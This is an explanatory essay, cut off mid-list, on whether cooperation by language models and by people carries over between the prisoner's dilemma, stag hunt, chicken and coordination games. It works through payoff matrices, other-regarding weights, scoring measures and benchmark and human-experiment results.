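# Do language models cooperate consistently across the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken and coordination games?

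## The games and what counts as cooperating in each

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The smallest games have two players with two actions each. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play one such game a hundred times, and economists, psychologists and biologists have used games of this kind to study cooperation ever since. More recently, researchers have tried the same games on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They show a model the payoffs, ask it to choose, and count how often it picks the action they have labelled cooperative. The game is often the prisoner's dilemma, and a model that cooperates in it easily gets a reputation for being cooperative.

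How often a model cooperates in one game may say very little about how often it cooperates in another. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models written scenarios built on several two-player games and counted how often the models' choices produced the best total result for the two sides. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did this more often than Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the prisoner's dilemma (59% against 18%), but less often in the stag hunt (31% against 85%).

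Part of the trouble is the word "cooperate", which covers rather different behaviour from game to game. To see how, one needs the payoffs.

### Four payoffs

Call one action "cooperate" and the other "defect", and suppose that both players face the same payoffs. Then four numbers describe the whole game:

- R is what a player gets when both cooperate (the "reward").
- S is what a player gets for cooperating alone (the "sucker" payoff).
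- T is what a player gets for defecting alone (the "temptation" payoff).
- P is what a player gets when both defect (the "punishment").

The nicknames come from the prisoner's dilemma and fit the other games badly, but researchers still use them. The order of the four numbers, called the payoff structure, determines what kind of game it is.

The matrices below all have R = 10 and P = 5, so only T and S change between games. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) used the same values in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, an experiment with 541 people at a fair in Barcelona. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first. For each game it helps to know both the Nash equilibria, meaning the pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and the outcome with the largest total payoff, since the two often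 differ.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Here T > R > P > S.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| Defect | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). A player who defects gets 12 instead of 10 if the partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the partner defects. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it is better whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It leaves each player with 5, when both could have had 10 by cooperating.

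Mutual cooperation has the largest total payoff in this matrix, 20 against 14 and 10. The payoff order alone does not guarantee this; the game must also satisfy 2R > T + S. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of the game, but other authors only sometimes do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). When the condition fails, two players who repeat the game do best by taking turns defecting.

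In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates scores 2 points fewer than by defecting if the partner cooperates, and 3 fewer if the partner defects. Cooperating therefore means giving up points whatever the player believes the partner will do. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some writers treat the game as a choice between selfishness and altruism.

### The stag hunt

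Lower T from 12 to 8 and leave everything else alone. The order becomes R > T > P > S.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| Defect | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag is cooperating and hunting hare is defecting. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, and it has the largest total payoff. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who hunts stag alone gets only 2. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise.

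A self-interested player's best choice depends on the probability q that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 10q + 2(1 − q), and hunting hare has one of 8q + 5(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.6, so cooperating is better only when q is higher than that. A player who has no idea what the partner will do, and so sets q at one half, should hunt hare. Game theorists call the hare outcome "risk-dominant" in such a case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general condition as T + P > R + S (here 13 > 12). Under a more cautious rule, choosing the action with the better worst case, a player would hunt hare in every stag hunt. According to the encyclopedia entry, that rule is more sensible against an opponent who wants the player to lose than with a partner who would like both to do well.

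Cooperating in the stag hunt means relying on the partner, and it requires no sacrifice if the partner also cooperates. A player who hunts hare may be willing to cooperate but doubt that the other will. Some critics of the prisoner's dilemma prefer the stag hunt as a model of cooperation for this reason. They think a problem has no solution to find if its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium.

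### Chicken

Setting T back to 12 and raising S from 2 to 7 gives chicken, where T > R > S > P. Many papers call this game snowdrift or hawk-dove.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| Defect | 12, 7 | 5, 5 |

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Swerving counts as cooperating and driving on counts as defecting. If neither swerves, they crash. Each driver would most like to drive on while the other swerves, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. There are two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which both randomise.

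Cooperating in chicken means swerving. This can be generous when the partner would have swerved too, but it can also be self-protection, because against a partner who is certain to drive on, swerving gives a payoff of 7 and crashing gives a payoff of 5. With these payoffs, a self-interested player should cooperate whenever the partner's chance of cooperating is below one half. In the stag hunt, confidence in the partner is instead the reason to cooperate, so a self-interested player who becomes more trusting should cooperate more in the stag hunt and less in chicken.

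Which outcome has the highest total payoff depends more on the exact numbers here than in the other games. With the numbers above, two cooperators earn 20 between them, while a pair in which one player gives way and the other takes advantage earns 19. If T rises to 14, the second pair earns 21, though the order of the payoffs is unchanged. Cobben and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their scenarios, where mutual cooperation and an outcome in which one side concedes often had the same total payoff. Only mutual cooperation gave the worse-off player the highest payoff.

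### Harmony, and what the four games have in common

With T = 8 and S = 7 the conflict disappears. The order is R > T > S > P.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 7, 8 |
| Defect | 8, 7 | 5, 5 |

Cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, and it also gives the largest total payoff. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, call this game the Prisoner's Delight and describe it as an "anti-dilemma". Cooperating in it shows very little beyond an ability to read the payoffs. Defecting is more informative, since a player who defects has either misunderstood the game or cares about finishing ahead of the partner, 8 to 7, even if that means a lower payoff.

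Two payoff differences distinguish the four games. Temptation here means T minus R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, not the payoff T itself. The risk of cooperating is P minus S, the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Some authors call these differences greed and fear, respectively. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* specifies that the words refer only to payoff differences and imply nothing about what a player feels or thinks. That caution is worth keeping when the player is a language model.

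| Game | Payoff order | Temptation (T − R) | Risk of cooperating (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Yes (2) | Yes (3) |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Yes (2) | No (−2) |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | No (−2) | Yes (3) |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | No (−2) | No (−2) |

Researchers who run all four games usually want a single definition of cooperation. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues define it as a choice that "promotes the general interest", and defection as one that serves the player's own interest at the expense of others. This fits the prisoner's dilemma very well but the stag hunt less well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so someone who hunts hare takes nothing from a partner who is also hunting hare. In chicken, a driver who swerves to avoid a crash serves both their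 own interest and the general interest.

### Coordination and battle of the sexes

In some games, neither action can be called "cooperate", so the payoff labels R, S, T and P don't apply. The simplest example is a pure coordination game. Two people who want to meet must each pick one of two places, and either works as long as they pick the same one.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
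| Pick A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Pick B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both outcomes in which the players pick the same place are equilibria, and both give the largest total payoff. In a third equilibrium, each player picks by tossing a coin, and they miss each other half the time. The players' interests agree completely, but neither knows which place the other will pick, so failing to match is not a sign of selfishness.

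In battle of the sexes, sometimes called Bach or Stravinsky, both players still want to match, but the row player prefers to match on A and the column player prefers to match on B.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Pick B | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Again there are two equilibria in which the players match and one in which both randomise. The two matching outcomes tie for the largest total payoff, 17. No single action is cooperative here. Going to the partner's favourite looks generous, but if both players do this they end up in different places with nothing, just as they would if both insisted on their own favourite. If anything counts as cooperation, it is the pair's success in matching or, when they play many times, an arrangement for taking turns.

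Renaming the actions can make the game fit the four payoff letters. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) do this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, where they call it the "hero game" and set S > T > R ≥ P. Oddly, the lone cooperator then gets the highest payoff, so "cooperating" means insisting on one's own favourite, and the "hero" who rescues both players from a mismatch does so by defecting. McAvoy and colleagues state that the game falls outside their definition of a social dilemma, which requires, among other things, that a defector earn more than the cooperator it meets.

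Experiments on models can therefore use two measures. A cooperation rate is the share of choices in which a player takes the action labelled cooperative, so it applies only to games that have such an action. Welfare accuracy, which Cobben and colleagues report, is the share of plays that reach the outcome with the largest total payoff. It applies to all six games, but it scores the pair's choices together rather than each player's separately. In battle of the sexes, for example, one player's choice is neither right nor wrong until the other has chosen.

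### One round or many

The games described so far are one-shot, meaning the players meet only once, so a player's choice can't affect how its partner treats it later. In repeated play, the same two players play multiple rounds and remember what happened, so each can reward cooperation and punish defection.

Whether that helps in the prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose both know that there will be exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so it is an ordinary one-shot game and both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating can't earn cooperation later, and both defect again. The same reasoning carries back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that perfectly rational players, each sure of the other's rationality, defect throughout.

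People mostly do not behave like that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's hundred-round game, attributed this to people's inability to reason back through so many moves. But David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that both players can rationally cooperate until near the end if one thinks the other might be playing "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

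If each round may be followed by another, with some fixed probability, there is no known last round from which to start backward induction. Suppose two players using the matrix above cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Defecting gains a player 2 points once (12 instead of 10) but loses 5 points in every later round (5 instead of 10). Cooperation is therefore stable if the chance of a further round is at least 2/7, or about 29%.

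A known last round undermines cooperation much less in the other games than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the final round, so the argument for defecting does not apply. In chicken and battle of the sexes, players can alternate between the two unequal equilibria through the last round. Announcing the number of rounds therefore makes cooperation harder to justify particularly in the prisoner's dilemma, and may explain part of any gap between that game and the others.

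### How many games there are

The named games are a small selection of the possible games with two players and two choices each. If each player ranks the four outcomes with no ties, there are 24 possible rankings per player and 24 × 24 = 576 games. Many of these are the same game with the rows or columns swapped, and *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) counts 144 after removing these duplicates. If games that differ only in which player is listed first are also treated as the same, 78 remain, of which 12 are symmetric.

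In 2005, David Robinson and David Goforth arranged the 144 types in a 12-by-12 "periodic table" that places similar games next to each other. Swapping the two highest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma for both players turns it into the stag hunt, and swapping the two lowest turns it into chicken. The version of pure coordination described above is not in the table because it has tied payoffs.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test for language models, *TMGBench*, on the complete table of 144 game types. Without randomised strategies, 108 of the types have one Nash equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. The 108 are the games in which at least one player has a dominant action, which settles what the other should do. Wang and colleagues asked models to find the equilibria, and that question has a right answer for every type. A cooperation rate is harder to define across the whole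 table, because most of the types give the two players different payoff orders, and for many of those it is unclear which action, if any, should count as cooperative.

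## What theory lets one number predict across games

The simplest theory of a general disposition to cooperate is that a player maximises its own payoff plus a fixed weight, a, times the partner's payoff. A player with a = 0 is self-interested, and one with a = 1 weighs the partner's points as much as its own. If a player keeps the same weight in every game, measuring it in one should be enough to predict the player's choices in the others.

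A weight above zero changes the game a player in effect faces. For a player with weight a, the four outcomes are worth:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + aR | S + aT |
| Defect | T + aS | P + aP |

*Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011) applies a matrix of this kind to all four games with a "cooperate" action. Other researchers instead add a fraction of the total payoff to the player's own. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) shows that the usual versions differ only in scale, so the choice between them makes little difference.

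### When the weight is enough

From the matrix, cooperating is better against a cooperator if a is greater than (T − R)/(R − S), and better against a defector if a is greater than (P − S)/(T − P). Each fraction is what the player loses by cooperating divided by what the partner gains. The losses, T − R and P − S, are the temptation and the risk of cooperating from the previous section. A player whose weight a exceeds both fractions should cooperate whatever it expects the partner to do.

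Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate a closely related number. They suppose that each player keeps a share of its own reward and hands the rest to the other, and ask how large the kept share can be before cooperation stops being dominant. The answer is 3/4 in their prisoner's dilemma and 2/3 in both their chicken game and their stag hunt. As values of a, these are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2. (*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps.)

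One number predicts a good deal about cooperation in these three games. A player with a weight of 0.6 cooperates in all of them, while a player with a weight of 0.4 is certain to cooperate only in the prisoner's dilemma. But Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the other player does. Many stag hunts and chicken games don't meet that condition, and the weight predicts much less in those games.

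### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperating with a cooperator loses the player 2 points and gives the partner 3 more, so it requires a weight of at least 2/3 on the partner's payoff. Cooperating with a defector loses the player 1 point and gives the partner 4 more, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. Defection is therefore dominant below 1/4, and cooperation is dominant only from 2/3.

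When a is between 1/4 and 2/3, the player in effect faces chicken. At a = 1/2, for example, the four outcomes are worth 5 (T), 4.5 (R), 2.5 (S) and 1.5 (P), which is the payoff order of chicken. A player with a = 1/2 does best to cooperate if its partner's chance of cooperating is below 2/3, and to defect if it is higher. Two players with the same concern for their partners can therefore make opposite choices, with the player that expects less cooperation choosing to cooperate.

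Other payoffs produce a different game between the two thresholds. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 12, 10, 5 and 2), the thresholds are 1/4 against a cooperator and 3/7 against a defector. A player between them in effect faces a stag hunt, so it cooperates only if it is confident enough that its partner will too.

Lorè and Heydari used a prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. No weight a up to 1 on the partner's payoff makes cooperation dominant in this game, because the total payoff is 12 when only one player defects and 10 when both cooperate. A player with a = 1 would defect if it thought the partner more than 75% likely to cooperate. Defection is therefore weak evidence of selfishness here, even though the payoffs are in the standard order.

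### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, even a selfish player wants to hunt stag if the partner does. If the partner hunts hare, a player who switches from hare to stag loses 2 points and the partner gains only 1. The player would switch only if it valued the partner's points at least twice as much as its own, so no weight up to 1 makes cooperation dominant. Even a player who cared only about the total would hunt hare with a hare hunter, since the total is 4 if both hunt hare and 3 if only one does.

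Concern for the partner lowers the confidence a player needs to hunt stag. Hunting stag is the better choice if the partner's chance of hunting stag is above (2 − a)/(3 + 3a). That threshold is 2/3 for a selfish player, 1/3 at a = 1/2 and 1/6 at a = 1. A very considerate player will therefore hunt stag even when the partner is fairly unlikely to. The choice still depends on what the player expects, since a selfish player who puts the partner's chance above 2/3 will also hunt stag, and a considerate player who is sure of hunting alone will not.

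Apt and Schäfer make a similar point with a coordination game in which both players get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, however much weight the players give to the total payoff. Their measure, the selfishness level, is the smallest fraction of the total that must be added to each player's payoff to make an outcome with the largest total an equilibrium. It is 1 for their prisoner's dilemma, equivalent to a = 1/2 here. It is 0 for any stag hunt in which mutual cooperation gives the largest total, since mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. At a level of 0, neither player gains by deviating alone from that best outcome, but the players may still fail to reach it.

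Considerate players can even do worse than selfish ones. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies large populations in which some members choose whatever raises total welfare and the rest are selfish. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma with T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1, a wholly selfish population defects and averages 20 points. If at least 47% of the population are altruists, there is also an equilibrium in which 47% of the population cooperates and the average falls to about 16.

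Hill and colleagues prove that this kind of harm is possible only if R + P is at least S + T, roughly the case in which matching the partner matters more than helping. This worst case is fragile because the altruists in it are exactly indifferent between their two actions. A few more cooperators would make cooperating the better choice for the others.

### Chicken

In chicken, more cooperation can mean a lower total payoff. Lorè and Heydari used T = 10, R = 5, S = 3 and P = 2. Two players who both swerve earn 10 between them, but if one swerves and the other drives on they earn 13. Suppose that each player swerves with the same probability and that they choose independently. Their expected total is then:

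| Each player's cooperation rate | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 17% (the equilibrium for selfish players who randomise) | 6.7 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 75% | 10.75 |
| 100% | 10 |

A cooperation rate of 100% is therefore inefficient, and produces no more than a rate of 50%. The best rate is 75%, which is also the equilibrium rate for two players with a = 1 who both randomise. Even at that rate, the players fall well short of 13. To reach it, they need a way to settle who swerves, such as a rule that the driver on the left does. Concern for the partner doesn't settle this, because two equally considerate drivers have equally good reasons to swerve.

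The weight still affects the choice, as it did in the stag hunt. A selfish player should swerve only if the partner's chance of swerving is below 1/6, and a player with a = 1 should swerve if it is below 3/4. But between those values either choice is possible, depending on what the player expects.

### Battle of the sexes

In battle of the sexes, concern for the partner does not determine whose favourite to choose. With the payoffs of the previous section (10 for matching on one's own favourite, 7 for matching on the partner's), a selfish player should choose its own favourite if it thinks the partner is at least 41% likely to choose that option too. For a fully considerate player (a = 1), the threshold rises to 50%, because both matching outcomes are worth 17 points.

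Szabó and Szolnoki use O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi* to illustrate how two players who defer to each other can both lose out. A husband pawns his watch to buy combs for his wife's hair, while she sells her hair to buy a fob for his watch. They call the general problem the "lovers' dilemma". If players cared only about each other's payoffs, each would adopt the other's preferences, and the game would still be battle of the sexes, with their preferred outcomes swapped.

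### Beliefs and conventions

The weight alone is therefore not enough to predict play in any of these games. The stag hunt and chicken also require a belief about what the partner will do, and battle of the sexes also requires something more, usually a convention both players know.

Simulations by Szabó and Szolnoki suggest that much of the difficulty comes from having to guess what the other player will do. They placed players on a grid and let them revise their choices one at a time in response to their neighbours' current choices. When players weighted their neighbours' payoffs equally with their own and rarely made mistakes, the population reached the arrangement with the highest total payoff in all four games. When that arrangement required neighbours to make opposite choices, cooperators and defectors settled into a chessboard pattern. Players in a one-shot game have no current choice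 to respond to, and the same weighting helps them less.

Language models can also change their behaviour greatly from game to game without any sign of greater concern for the partner. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Most of the models also tested on other games hunted stag at high rates, and most swerved about 90% of the time in chicken. That is the equilibrium rate for selfish players in the version used, where a crash costs each player 10 points. All three results are compatible with zero weight on the partner's payoff, though the cooperation rates range from about 0% to about 90%. The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so a low weight is hardly surprising, and the result is weak evidence of how they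 would behave without that instruction.

Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change was complete by 60% to 80%. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the pair's joint welfare. It increasingly relied on the idea that a similar player would reach the same decision, so cooperating made the partner's cooperation more likely. This belief differs from the ones above, which treat the partner's choice as independent of one's own. The result still shows that a model's cooperation rate can go from one extreme to the other for reasons unrelated to altruism.

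### Four candidate scores

Researchers can measure cooperativeness with a single score in at least four ways: the cooperation rate, the share of attainable welfare (the pair's total payoff divided by the largest possible total), the points a player earns for itself, and the weight a inferred from its choices. The table uses the payoffs above to give all four scores for a player who always cooperates and plays against a copy of itself. In battle of the sexes, the player always defers.

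| Score | Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | Stag hunt | Chicken | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
| Share of attainable welfare | 100% | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| Own points, out of the most possible | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inferred weight a | At least 1/4 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

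The cooperation rate is the easiest to measure, but its meaning changes with the game, and it is undefined in battle of the sexes because neither action is in itself cooperative.

The share of attainable welfare has the same definition in every game, but it describes the pair of players rather than either individual. When one player defects on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, both get a score of 83%. In chicken, a driver who never swerves gets a perfect score if the partner always swerves.

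The share also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma earns 33% of the attainable total, but adding 10 points to every payoff raises this to 85% without changing anyone's incentives. Apt and Schäfer note that standard measures of inefficiency built on such ratios have this defect, but their selfishness level does not. Measuring the share on a scale from the worst total to the best would remove this dependence.

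Points earned are a fair measure of success, but they depend heavily on the partner. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 points per round against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. In pure coordination, a player can do well only if its partner does equally well, but in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken it can do best at the partner's expense. So a high ranking by points may reflect helping the partner in one game and exploiting it in another.

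Of the four, only the inferred weight is meant to describe the player's motives, and it has the same meaning in every game. But a player's choices do little to narrow it down. In the stag hunt and chicken games above, either action is compatible with every weight from 0 to 1, given a suitable belief. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation implies only that the weight is at least 1/4, and defection only that it is at most 2/3.

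One way round this is to estimate a language model's preferences and the flaws in its decision-making together. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fit a model with weights for the player's own payoff, the others' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. They also estimate how far ahead the language model plans and how often it chooses at random or repeats its last action. They do this because cooperation may come from concern for the other player, an expectation of reciprocity or a mistaken idea of what the other will do.

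Results from Abels and colleagues offer some support for the idea of a stable disposition. Across three group dilemmas about contributing to or sharing a resource, a model fitted to choices in one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard tests from behavioural economics did not consistently predict choices in the games. However, the fitted model needed a set of parameters rather than one, and the study did not include chicken or battle of the sexes.

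### A prediction about correlations

Suppose that players differ in their concern for the partner (their weight) and, separately, in how likely they think the partner is to cooperate. The theory then makes a prediction that one can test without measuring either. A higher weight makes cooperation more attractive in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Optimism about the partner makes it more attractive in the stag hunt and less attractive in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, optimism has no effect if the temptation equals the risk of cooperating, as it does with the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues used.

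As a rough approximation, let A stand for a player's concern and B for its optimism, both measured on the same scale and unrelated to each other. Then the tendency to cooperate is:

- A in the prisoner's dilemma
- A + B in the stag hunt
- A − B in chicken

If A and B vary equally, behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma should have a correlation of about 0.71 with behaviour in each of the other two games, the stag hunt and chicken. The correlation between those two should be close to zero, because the shared concern raises it as much as the opposite effects of optimism lower it.

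The same pattern can be derived without reference to beliefs. The prisoner's dilemma combines the risk of cooperating found in the stag hunt with the temptation to defect found in chicken. If players' responses to risk and temptation are unrelated, behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma should correlate with behaviour in each of the other two games, but behaviour in the stag hunt should not correlate with behaviour in chicken.

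Real choices are noisy and mostly all-or-nothing, so the figure of 0.71 should not be taken literally. The correlation between the stag hunt and chicken is more informative. A clearly positive correlation means that players differ mainly in a general concern for others, as a single score requires, while a clearly negative one means that they differ mainly in what they expect of their partners.

The test also needs players who differ, because if every model defects in the prisoner's dilemma, their choices in that game cannot correlate with their choices in any other. And it assumes that players weigh payoffs, though they may instead follow simpler rules, as many people seem to (the next section describes some). The scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* allow a test on language models, which the section on high-stakes scenarios covers.

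Defenders of a single score can reasonably reply that it is useful as an average over a stated set of games even if it predicts poorly for any one of them. The approximation above supports this, because the effects of optimism in the stag hunt and chicken cancel out and the three tendencies add up to 3A. An average over all three games would then be a better measure of general concern than either the stag hunt or chicken alone.

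That depends on which games go into the average. If a second stag hunt replaces chicken, the sum becomes 3A + 2B, and optimistic players look more considerate than they are. The average also hides differences that may matter a great deal. Across stag hunt and chicken, a model that always hunts stag and never swerves has the same average as one that always swerves and never hunts stag, but someone choosing between them would want to know which game the model was going to play.

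## How consistent people are across the same games

Experimenters have studied these games with human players for decades, but mostly one game at a time. Such studies measure how often people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but not whether those who cooperate also swerve in chicken. Testing this requires the same people to play several games.

### The Barcelona experiment

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues did this with 541 visitors to a games fair in Barcelona in December 2014. Each player saw a payoff matrix on a tablet. R and P stayed at 10 and 5, as in the first section, while T and S could be any whole numbers from 5 to 15 and from 0 to 10, respectively. That makes 121 matrices, with 25 for each of the four games with a "cooperate" action and 21 on the borders between games.

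In each round, every player got a new random partner and a new random matrix. The two actions appeared as colours, so nobody saw the words "cooperate" and "defect". Players learned the result of each round, but not who their partner was or how many rounds (between 13 and 18) they would play. Every 40 points earned a ticket in a lottery for four €50 shopping vouchers.

The players made 8,366 choices. The table compares their cooperation rates with the average rate across the symmetric equilibria for selfish players, in which both players follow the same strategy.

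| Game | People | Selfish players in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 29% | 0% |
| Chicken | 40% | 50% |
| Stag hunt | 46% | 50% |
| Harmony | 80% | 100% |
| All 121 matrices | 49% | 50% |

People cooperated far more in the prisoner's dilemma than theory predicts for selfish players, and far less in the harmony game. These differences cancel out, so the overall average cooperation rate is almost exactly what theory predicts.

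Many people play the stag hunt and chicken quite differently, although the averages also suggest that people hardly distinguish the two games. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues found that the overall cooperation rate depended almost entirely on S − T, the difference between the two players' payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects, and little on which of the two games people were playing.

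### Four rules and a remainder

The researchers described each person by their cooperation rates in the four games. They then used k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups people with similar rates together, with the number of groups, k, chosen beforehand. They did not define the types of people in advance.

The researchers tried every number of groups from 2 to 20, with 200 runs for each, and scored the results by how compact and well separated the groups were. Five and six groups scored best, and the researchers chose five because its score varied much less from run to run.

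They then looked at the individual matrices in which each group cooperated. Four of the groups roughly followed a simple rule:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > P | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimist | 20% | R > T | No | No | Yes | Yes |
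| Trustful | 17% | Always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undefined | 12% | About half the time | Half | Half | Half | Half |

Optimists choose the action with the best possible result. In a stag hunt with T = 8, cooperating can earn 10 and defecting at most 8, so they cooperate even if their partner is unlikely to. Pessimists follow the cautious worst-case rule from the first section, so they always hunt hare in the stag hunt and always swerve in chicken. Neither rule depends on the partner's payoff, so optimists and pessimists can cooperate often without caring about the other player.

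Envious people cooperate only when doing so can't leave them behind their partner. They therefore cooperate in only 19 of the 25 harmony matrices, and in no prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken game. In the first section's harmony game, they defect because cooperating could leave them with 7 and their partner with 8.

"Trustful" is the least certain of the names, because trust alone doesn't explain why this group cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify a clear motive for the group's behavior, and note that the group closely resembles people psychologists call altruistic.

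A clustering algorithm will produce groups even from random data, so the researchers repeated the analysis with everyone's choices replaced by random draws from the common pool of choices. No number of groups stood out as best. With the real data, five groups remained the best choice even after they removed 300 of the 541 people at random. The five groups had similar mixes of ages and of men and women.

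So the groups are probably real, but people follow their group's rule only loosely. A perfect pessimist would always swerve in chicken and hunt hare in the stag hunt, and a perfect optimist would never do either. On average, the pessimists made these cautious choices 73% of the time and the optimists 32%. Some of this looseness may come from poor measurement. Each person made about 15 choices, or three or four per game, so one careless tap could change their cooperation rate in a game by 25 points or more.

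### The same average for opposite players

Optimists and pessimists both cooperate 50% of the time across the four matrices from the first section, but they make opposite choices in the stag hunt and chicken. They are human examples of the problem with averages raised at the end of the previous section.

A player's score depends a good deal on whether the other player is an optimist or a pessimist. In the stag hunt, two optimists get 10 points each, two pessimists get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the optimist gets 2 and the pessimist 8. In chicken, two optimists get 5 each because neither swerves, two pessimists both swerve and get 10 each, and in a mixed pair the optimist gets 12 and the pessimist 7.

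People in the undefined group also cooperate about half the time. Together with the optimists and pessimists, they make up 53% of the participants, so more than half of the participants would have an average close to 50%, which would reveal very little about what they do in a particular game. The average is more useful for the trustful, who cooperate about 100% of the time, and the envious, who cooperate about 20% of the time.

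The types also fit the correlations predicted in the previous section. Suppose that everyone follows their type's rule exactly and the undefined toss a coin. The shares in the table then imply these correlations between people's underlying cooperation rates:

| Pair of games | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt | 0.57 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and chicken | 0.55 |
| Stag hunt and chicken | 0.05 |

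These figures come from idealised rules, and real choices would give weaker correlations because people don't follow the rules exactly. Even under the idealised rules, the correlation between the stag hunt and chicken is near zero. Someone who swerves in chicken has a 45% chance of hunting stag, compared with 41% for someone who drives on.

We can infer much more about a person from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma than from defection, because the envious, the optimists and the pessimists all defect, and together they make up 71% of the participants. Someone who cooperates has an 87% chance of hunting stag in the stag hunt, compared with 30% for someone who defects.

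### The case for a general trait

Other researchers have found people to be more consistent than this. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand proposed that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general and lasting inclination to pay a cost to benefit others. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, describe the experiment behind the idea. In it, 576 people made one decision in each of four cooperative roles:

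- In the dictator game, a player divides some money with a stranger, who has no say.
- In the trust game, a sender can pass money to a partner, and the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three.
- The partner in the trust game then decides how much to send back.
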